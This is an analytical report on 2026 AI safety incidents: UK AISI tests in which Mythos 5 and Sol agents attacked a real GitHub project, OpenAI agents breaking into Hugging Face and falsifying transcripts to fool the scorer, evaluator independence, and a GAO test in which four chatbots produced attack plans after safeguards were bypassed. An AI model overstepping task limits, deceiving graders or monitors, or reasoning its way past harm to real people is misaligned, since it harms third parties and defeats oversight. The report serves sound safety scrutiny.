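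### The objection that the setup was artificial

Both companies responded on 4 August, the day the institute published. OpenAI wrote that the incidents happened under specific conditions and with reduced safeguards that "did not reflect ordinary deployment". Anthropic thanked the institute and said it was investigating. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that Anthropic also called the conditions "deliberately permissive" and unrepresentative of any of its production models, and noted that the prompts had set no specific restrictions on internet use.

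The institute had already conceded most of this. It repeats in its report that the public cannot get these models in this configuration, and it explains that testers turn off the classifiers and allow internet access to find the most a model can do. This is common practice and the right way to measure capability.

The institute designed the test to measure the models' capabilities, but the most important result was about their conduct. In its reply, the institute defends the design as a test of capability but doesn't establish that it gives a fair picture of conduct. The conditions were clearly unrepresentative in one respect, because ordinary customers seldom tell a model to break into a network and then leave it alone for days with an open connection. A rate measured under those conditions can't be applied to someone who uses Claude to write emails.

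Still, the missing classifiers explain less than the companies implied. A classifier can block a malicious message, but developers train the model itself not to invent a false identity. The institute tested that same trained model without the classifiers, so the testers saw how it behaves when training is the only safeguard.

The objection is also weaker for Mythos 5 than for Sol. iTnews notes that Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5 to its Glasswing partners, who use it for security work. Their conditions are much closer to the institute's than a consumer chatbot's are, though they are not identical and other protections may apply.

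Anthropic's point about the prompts is accurate but incomplete. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. They didn't cover what the agents could do on the internet. A human tester would easily have understood that a stranger's software project was off limits. The institute had thought so too, and had considered instructions about the internet unnecessary for models with alignment training (training to act as people intend and within the limits they set).

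Some of the confusion was avoidable. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the parties had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so each expected something different from the tests with internet access. OpenAI has since promised to review how it handles requests from outside testers for internet access or lowered safeguards. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. Both changes are sensible after such an incident, but they also give the companies more say over how their own models are tested. A developer that dislikes tests without safeguards now has a defensible reason to refuse one.

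### The institute's own mistakes

UK AISI acknowledged that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so the test in which it had told the agents to hack had the loosest restrictions.

The AI Security Institute also had a warning from its own cyber tests. On 21 July, four days before the runs began, it reported that every model in an analysis of those tests had sometimes tried to cheat, and that one attempt could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure. The institute responded by strengthening those systems further. No agent broke out of its sandbox in July, but the stronger systems did not protect a stranger on GitHub, whom the agents could reach through a connection the institute had opened on purpose.

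In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the permitted scope. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. That seems right, and an agent in that position should be judged somewhat less harshly. But agents also broke the limits in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

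The behaviour began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice it until the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching what the agents did during those three days, and the attack might have gone on longer if Mythos 5 had not used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. OpenAI says the institute told it about Sol on 3 August, the day before publication.

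Outside experts disagreed about the experiment's design but agreed that its monitoring was inadequate. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared the case with accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The causes differed, he said, but in every case the testers had failed to monitor: "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" and approved of the disclosure, but he agreed that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's current technology chief, made a similar point in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), warning that detection after the fact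 would not be enough.

The institute promised to justify internet access case by case, to monitor tests as they run, and to check that its tasks can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes and said there was still work to do. Its mistakes don't make the evidence about Mythos 5 less real, but they are relevant to whether developers and other governments should trust the institute with dangerous models.

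### Two analyses of the cause

In August the institute could not say how far Mythos 5 had thought the people were part of the game, which was the obvious excuse for its behaviour. In separate analyses published on 23 October, the institute and Anthropic both rejected that excuse.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model for the institute using simulated copies of the original test. They gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far, like those long-running agents use when the full record grows too long. They then either let the model carry on or asked it whether carrying on would do harm, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. In some versions, they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

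The edits did not reduce the rate of attack. When asked, Mythos 5 often agreed that the attack would hurt real people, but it attacked anyway. When left to reason by itself, it frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people were simulated. It never gave invalid reasons for concluding that they were real. If the model were simply confused, it should make errors in both directions. Its errors always favoured continuing the task, which looks like what the institute calls motivated reasoning, in which the model finds reasons for something it is going to do regardless.

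The targets in the copy were simulated, so Mythos 5's conclusion was true. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that the reasons the model gave did not support that conclusion, which weakens the argument that it had somehow detected the simulation and behaved reasonably. That argument is also hard to apply to the original incident, where the maintainer was a real person.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concentrates on the worst of the nine runs and also examines the other eight. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when the company restarted Mythos 5 from a particular point in the original record, the model began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The replays start after the model has already tried other routes and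 failed, so the 83 percent is not a rate for fresh runs. The comparison may also make the other three models look slightly better than they are, because they had to continue work that another model had begun.

Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic judged the behaviour severe. Its tone was harsher than in August and had been hardening for some time. On 30 July, the company had disclosed three other incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests, and had described them as closer to operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth, Anthropic withdrew that description. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It blamed biased reasoning, similar to what the institute called motivated reasoning, and reckless persistence in finishing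 the task.

Anthropic had said, as reassurance about those four incidents, that the agents never tried to coordinate with one another or hide what they had done. But in the July incident, during the institute's test, one agent invited others to join in, and a Mythos 5 agent edited its posts to make them look innocent.

Both October analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and both treat its talk of simulations as a symptom of the problem rather than an excuse for it. They differ in emphasis. Anthropic's results can be read as showing that one model was unusually bad, and in September the company had called Mythos 5 an outlier. Järviniemi and colleagues found the problem especially prominent in Mythos 5 but saw similar results in models from other companies. Both can be right, since a model can be the worst example of a common fault, but a developer that has already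 replaced Mythos 5 with a newer version has more to gain from treating it as an outlier.

Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, The Indian Express reports, while Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. Anthropic's September tests support both statements. Its new live monitors caught the earlier incidents reliably, but a separate monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic's assurance is therefore credible only for monitors that judge a model's actions without relying on its stated reasons.

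Neither author was neutral, since one had left internet access open and the other had trained the model. In August the institute said it planned to commission an independent review from METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and that the two were still deciding its scope. Anthropic has an agreement for METR to investigate the four other incidents, with access to Anthropic's staff and records.

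### Better training, or recognition of a test

Newer Claude models attacked less often in these experiments. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two October analyses differ on the reason. One explanation is that training has improved, and the other is that newer models are better at noticing a test and behave well because of it. Only an improvement of the first kind would carry over to real use.

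In September, Anthropic had set out its evidence for the training explanation, which it offered as a hypothesis. In its copy of a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Biased reasoning had generally declined from one production model to the next. The best evidence was that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the company had kept out of the training material. Anthropic found no single root cause.

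The attack rates of 80 and 30 percent can't settle whether the newer model is less willing to attack. A newer model could attack as readily as Mythos 5 when it takes the situation at face value, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test in five of every eight runs and attacked in 80 percent of the rest, its overall attack rate would be 30 percent. Its training would have taught it only to recognise tests, and in a real network with no sign of a test, it would still attack 80 percent of the time.

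Recognising a test can also make a model more likely to cause harm. Anthropic noticed that in its copies of the tests, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. A model may feel free to attack because it thinks nobody involved is real, or hold back because it thinks it is being tested on whether it will attack. The rates of harmful actions in simulations could therefore overstate or understate the real-world rates, and Anthropic is cautious about how far they generalise.

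Experimenters can partly separate the explanations by keeping the task fixed and varying how real the surroundings look. Anthropic did this with the record of its own Mythos 5 incident. Stronger hints that the situation was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the institute's version, a plain statement that the target was a real person did not stop the model. The incidents and the wording of the evidence differed, but the gap between the results is a reason not to treat either as the model's fixed limit. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence because there is no test for the model to recognise, but the developers hold those records.

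For now, the most useful guidance comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model may have noticed the test. This applies to the newer Claude models' lower rates of bad behaviour, whatever the cause turns out to be.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

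After July the institute tested for this behaviour directly. On 28 September it published a simulation based on the same kind of attack, this time with no real person as the target. AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models did.

A model may have a higher rate because it is more willing to break the rules, or because it is a better hacker and gets further when it tries. The second explanation is relevant to Astra, which OpenAI concluded meets its "critical" threshold for cyber capability. Suppose two models each try an attack in 30 percent of runs, but one succeeds in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of three. They would complete attacks in 27 and 10 percent of runs, despite being equally willing. This problem arises when a test counts completed attacks instead of attempts. The distinction hardly matters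 to a victim, but it matters a great deal for judging whether OpenAI's alignment training has got worse.

OpenAI, by contrast, states in its safety overview of Astra that the model is less likely than Sol overall to violate security and safety restrictions. This general claim is based on the company's own tests and does not address the institute's simulation, which OpenAI does not appear to have rebutted publicly. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, found the company's comparison of the two generations unintentionally comical, given what independent testers had seen. She was writing for Socket, a company that sells protection against supply-chain attacks, but OpenAI's comparison is in tension with the independent findings.

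The two claims may both be true, because OpenAI averaged over many kinds of restriction and the institute looked at one. A model could respect most limits better than its predecessor but respect this one less, or it could simply be better at completing the attack. The averages may also depend on what Astra had seen in training. On 9 September, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training, and added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The institute reported failures of a relevant kind less than three weeks later.

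OpenAI does regard this kind of conduct as a serious risk. In its account of preparing Astra for release, it says a model this capable could do severe cyber harm either through a malicious user or by acting without authority. The institute's simulation tested the second of these risks. OpenAI says it has to guard against both during development as well as before deployment.

### Who gets to test new models

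By the time the Astra result appeared, the institute's access to new models was in question. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. Kelly adds that this was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

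The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Sean Cairncross heads. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, Cairncross also told CAISI in June to stop publishing. A senior American official told Politico that the request was made because "they're American companies", and said this had been the policy with every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly by the time he published, so their own reasons are unknown.

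By that account, the White House asked for a delay. Because both companies had already released the models, a delay was enough to rule out a British test before launch. The official's claim about a standing policy is difficult to check. UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June, which is consistent with a rule that the Americans test first, provided they finish early enough for the British to test before launch too.

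The stated reason for the request is national priority, and there is no good evidence for another. A government that knew about the July incident, in which a British test spilled onto the internet, would have had reasonable grounds for caution about sharing more powerful models, but the official didn't mention it. The Astra result can't have been the cause, because the institute published it after the request.

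The institute has kept some of the companies' cooperation. A month after the request, it and Anthropic published their analyses of the July incident on the same day, and AISI's experiments covered models from several providers. It is less clear whether AISI later received the September models. Its list of posts up to 26 October includes none about tests of Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, though it doesn't publish all its tests.

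The founding remit in AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* covers models before and after deployment, so the institute can do some work without a developer's help. It can buy access like any other customer and test the product as sold. It can also download open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, and test them as it likes, or refine its methods on older models it still has, as it did with Mythos 5 in October.

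Testing through a customer account does not replace early access. The account comes with the classifiers on, and its owner may lose it after enough suspicious requests. Without the developers' help, the institute could not have run the July test as it did, and it could not have tested Mythos 5 at all, because Anthropic does not sell that model to the public. Users have also already been exposed to any flaw that testers find after release.

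The phrase "international partners" understates the public's stake in this. CAISI publishes nothing about American models, so if it tests them first and the British institute tests them late, the public may have no government findings to read until the models have been in use for weeks. The one remedy the British institute could adopt without anyone's permission is to publish, for each major release, whether it had access, from what date, and to which version. This would not give it access to a model that a developer was withholding, but the developer would at least have to explain why.

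## Independent investigators and the attack on Hugging Face

When government testers see new models late or not at all, private investigators become the main outside check on developers' claims about those models. Their hardest investigation so far followed a July 2026 attack in which test agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety groups, study its records. The researchers published a joint report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own. Their report described the agents' behaviour in far more detail than OpenAI's and differed from it on two points. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had trained the models or handled early warnings, because the agreed scope excluded both.

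### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified software flaw to break into a practice target and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran with reduced safeguards in sandboxes that had no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a shared package store. Some tasks appear to have been impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass. From 8 July they left one another messages in the names of Artifactory folders and exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. Over the next three days, agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

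Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's decisive alert came only on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found OpenAI's Artifactory address in its own investigation. The attribution is unusually firm because the two companies' separate records matched. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and announced the outside assessment eight days later.

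### What the investigators saw

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood, write in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI first offered them two days on its premises. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and got about 200 more on request. They also received a copy of the message board. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

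On a second visit, the investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators could trace only three of these to an agent. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back for two more days and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. This time they traced 99 of 100 random messages to agents in the set. With a sample this small, the true figure could be about 95 percent, which would still be very good coverage.

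The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If OpenAI had limited them to the original two days, they would have missed this finding, which is one of the two points on which they disagree with the company.

The investigators still could not read most of what they had, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (pieces of words). They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although Sol was one of the two models in the attack. In one case an attacking agent had submitted malicious code under an innocent description, and the Sol agent that reviewed the episode did not make the deception clear. A second reviewing agent then suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators say they can't rule out that Sol misled them deliberately. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't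 look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's complaint that the agents' analysis was often wrong or overconfident.

Their counts therefore need care. At least 20 percent of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but earlier estimates with looser criteria were near 50 percent. The figure of 700 attackers is also Sol's count, and it includes agents that did only preparatory work, such as searching for exposed credentials. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) overstated this by reporting that all 700 "directly attacked" the company.

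### Who paid and who could edit

METR took no fee, following its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. That is a lot of computing, but METR could hardly use it for anything else, so it seems a minor threat to the investigators' independence. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not query the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and they had to ask for data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves.

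OpenAI had more influence over the text. It had agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could redact anything else that was not public. It removed details of how the research model had been trained and used, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from over a hundred in the private version. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This is useful because readers at least learn where something important is missing.

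OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher. The last rounds of redaction ran from 19 to 24 August. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so nobody reconciled the two reports.

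A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for these terms and asked for access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The comparison is fair on editorial control, but METR was investigating by invitation, without the board's legal powers.

### Where the two reports agree and differ

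| Question | METR and Redwood | OpenAI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many agents took part? | About 1,200 used the board and about 700 joined the attack | Gives no count in its account of the attack | METR and Redwood add this |
| Which models? | About 95% an unreleased research model, about 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly the research model, with Sol involved | Agree |
| Why attack Hugging Face? | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked | To find solutions to the tasks | Differ |
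| Did agents falsify records? | Yes, in small tests in about 7% of transcripts | No attempt affected the logs that graders or monitors see | Appear to conflict |
| How did training contribute? | Out of scope | Training sometimes rewarded cheating | Unchecked |
| How did staff handle early warnings? | Out of scope | They missed or underrated several | Unchecked |

The other disagreement is about the agents' motive. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task, so they already had the answers. Hundreds of them apparently still attacked Hugging Face because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended flaw. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's setup had no such check.

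OpenAI, by contrast, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Some of the evidence fits that, since agents asked for evaluation material and downloaded private benchmark files. But METR's explanation better explains why agents that already had the flags would keep attacking. Developers can stop a model from finding answers by hiding them, but attempts to deceive the grader are harder to deal with because the same skill could work against other kinds of oversight. Both reports found that the deception was aimed almost entirely at the automated scorer, with little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers.

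The agents had developed a way to falsify records by running one command while the transcript showed another. The investigators found the technique in at least 96 transcripts, always in small and obvious tests. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". OpenAI had recorded these transcripts itself, and the investigators guess that a scoring model would have read the same ones. Both reports could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, or if OpenAI did not count harmless tests. OpenAI could clear this up by naming the logs it meant. It plans to rely more on monitoring the models' written reasoning, and the outside report is mildly reassuring on that point because the investigators found no agents trying to falsify their reasoning.

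The reports also give different figures for the faulty tasks. The investigators cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, are impossible to exploit as intended. OpenAI says its models have never solved 198 tasks, or 22 percent of the total. If the creators are right, OpenAI's models must have "solved" at least 70 impossible tasks. That could have happened if the scorer did not check how an agent got its flag, though the creators' estimate may be too high.

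Impossible tasks clearly contributed to the attack. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 22 percent that had not been solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI had asked the investigators to add a question about the benchmark's influence, and the answer partly excuses the models. But the instructions clearly limited the agents to the intended flaw. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent soon took part.

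### What only OpenAI has reported

OpenAI's report is more damaging to the company than the outside one because it covers the weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on those weeks. An internal team saw an agent using a message board around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to communicate, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. It made repairs and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the events that led to the attack.

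OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the board at the time. This is believable, but an outside investigator should check it by asking who told whom, and the investigators had no mandate to do that. Through its lawyers, OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, and the public learns CrowdStrike's conclusions through OpenAI's report.

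No one outside OpenAI has checked its explanation of the cause either. The company reviewed past training and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for breaking out of their assigned environment, and that this behaviour increased over training. The finding is easier to believe because it is against OpenAI's interest. OpenAI also claims that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the attack. That claim serves the company's interest, and the investigators said only that the cyber classifiers seemed likely to have blocked many of the actions.

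In July, before its first visit, METR set out what a proper inquiry would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the planned repairs would work, which could take weeks or months. The investigators got six days. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a post on LessWrong, criticises OpenAI's report for quoting almost none of the models' or employees' reasoning. The outside report partly fills that gap for the models, but nothing fills it for the employees.

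### How politicians and experts used the findings

In September, soon after the reports came out, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI developers, but its probe reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so the reports can't have caused it.

California went further and sued OpenAI in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. The outside investigators can't help either side much with these claims, because their scope excluded OpenAI's management and whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. California's best public evidence about the company's culture is probably OpenAI's own account of the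 June alert.

Experts disagree about what the attack means, and the reports resolve only part of the disagreement. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected in July to the word "rogue", because OpenAI had given the models a hacking task and the access to do it. She blamed faulty reward functions, the rules used to score a model during training. OpenAI's later findings about training support that explanation, but the agents knowingly broke their instructions, which makes it harder to argue that they were only doing as they were told.

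Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argues in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) that it followed much the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, but without the ambition to take over. These are forecasts about future models. The investigators deliberately left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so their report only weakly supports such forecasts and does not refute them.

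### The promise of embedded evaluators

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models as they train.

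This is more access than in August, but less than Altman promised. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to and may withhold information on technical, security or intellectual property grounds. Transluce sees only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves. METR proposed in October that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as employees, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR proposed.

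In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi notes that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between the administration and AI companies, but did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the agreements plausibly meet the accord but not the pledge, and suspects OpenAI is retreating from it. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it could still widen access.

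Apollo's publication terms are better than METR's were in August. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The terms are weakest on what employees say, which Apollo can't publish unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. Apollo may report any refusal to confirm.

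It is less clear what Anthropic has done about its own pledge. METR has agreed to review Anthropic's four earlier incidents, but that differs from monitoring new models while a company trains them.

### How to judge an appraiser's independence

In the Hugging Face case, METR's independence depended less on money, the most familiar test, than on which questions it could ask and which records it could see. It took no fee, but it could not ask about the early warnings, and it would have missed most of the attack if OpenAI had not supplied more transcripts. METR also depends on OpenAI's invitations, and a company with four assessors can more easily do without one of them.

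| Appraiser | Access | Money | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July to August | OpenAI's security investigation | Hired through OpenAI's lawyers | Findings appear in OpenAI's report |
| METR and Redwood, August | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, over six days | No fee, about $400,000 in free model use | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| Apollo, from November | Unreleased models, training data and selected staff, for four months | Unclear | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material |
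| Gray Swan's public tracker, December | Released models | Gray Swan's own | Gray Swan |

Goodfire's position is also awkward because it will use its own software to help OpenAI debug training runs as well as assess them. ITPro reports that its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. This work may well make the models safer, but an evaluator that has helped fix a model has a stake in finding that the fix worked.

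Gray Swan, a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, has the most control over what it publishes and the least access. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, 12 of which the company developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. OpenAI's models do well in the tracker. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4 percent of single attempts to get help with chemical weapons, compared with 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9 and 6.2 percent. Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs on ordinary tasks, and Gemini 4 Neon in 8 percent.

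Those results raise a possible conflict of interest for Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and co-founder of Gray Swan. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and became chair of its Safety and Security Committee the following month. Christiano and Wiblin describe the committee as governing safety and security practices across OpenAI. If Kolter still held both roles when the tracker appeared, a company he helped found was grading safeguards he helped oversee. Christiano also sits on the committee and still advises CAISI, which is another example of how few people fill these posts.

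Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It would need such a policy even without Kolter, because it also does private evaluations for AI labs. A general promise is not enough in his case, so the policy should keep him out of the choice of tests and the scoring of OpenAI's models, and Gray Swan should disclose the connection beside those models' results.

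Some evidence counts against favouritism. Anthropic's models also had low rates of cheating. In Gray Swan's November contest, members of the public attacked models without knowing which they were. Attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3 percent of attempts, and most often against a Nemotron model from Nvidia, Gray Swan's partner, at 11.4 percent. Blind attacks by outsiders are harder to rig than a benchmark, so these results are better evidence for OpenAI than the scores above. Outsiders can reuse the tracker's published data, but they can't rerun the benchmarks, because Gray Swan, like CAISI, keeps its questions private.

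A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks is also consistent with the July attack, in which agents spent days on impossible tasks. The tracker could not have given warning of the attack, because the model that led it was never released.

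## The GAO's covert test of four chatbots

Like Gray Swan, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could test only models that were already on sale, but it didn't need anyone's permission. In spring 2026 its investigators used ordinary accounts to see whether Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini would help them plan an attack in the United States, and all four eventually did. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, appears to be the most detailed finding on American models that any American agency has published since the Biden administration. The companies mostly accepted that such failures happen, but they disputed how much the chatbots had contributed and whether the results still applied.

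### How the GAO ran the test

The GAO picked the four most used platforms, based on survey and web traffic data. With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios, one in which an attacker builds an explosive device to cause mass casualties and one in which an attacker targets the electrical grid to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026), the versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, Gemini 3 Flash and the GPT-5 series, the consumer models available that spring. Fable 5 and its stricter classifiers were released later.

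FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the test while it was underway. OpenAI and Anthropic had objected to UK AISI's July test because it used a configuration that ordinary customers can't get. That objection does not apply to the GAO's test, which used the products as sold.

Albeu's *Hetimi amerikan zbulon rrezikun* (2026), an Albanian news report, adds that the investigators posed as ordinary users who knew little about AI. Their prepared questions produced nothing harmful, and they succeeded only by asking follow-up questions based on the chatbots' answers. If that is right, the test is better evidence of how chatbots respond to persistent questioning in a long conversation than of how they handle a single dangerous request.

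The GAO labelled the platforms A to D and did not reveal which was which. It also withheld its prompts and its methods for bypassing the safeguards, so that nobody could use the report to repeat the tests. It published the main results for each platform, along with letters from all four companies. Readers got much less information in the Fable 5 dispute, where they learned of the government's case mainly from anonymous officials.

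Because the results are anonymous, a reader can't tell whether Claude helped with the explosive device or the grid. All four companies therefore share the blame for the worst result, and none can publicly answer for its own. But if the GAO had named the platforms, attackers would have known which one to use for each kind of help.

The GAO assigned the scenarios at random, which protects it from a charge of favouritism over which companies got the explosives scenario. But with only four platforms, random assignment could not make them comparable, as it does for groups in a medical trial with hundreds of patients. If a platform in the grid scenario complied sooner than one in the explosives scenario, the cause could have been the platform, the scenario or luck. Anthropic objected to comparisons between the models because they were tested on different scenarios. The GAO agreed that its tests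 did not support such comparisons, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026).

### What the investigators got

Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, but the investigators got past them each time with techniques the GAO describes as common, taking less than 12 hours per platform. Two platforms produced plans for an explosive device in a vehicle. Of the two in the grid scenario, one suggested a drone and the other firearms, although FedScoop reports drones for both. All four named specific targets. The GAO's summary reads as if all four also suggested when to attack, but its table shows that one gave no timing and another gave only a season.

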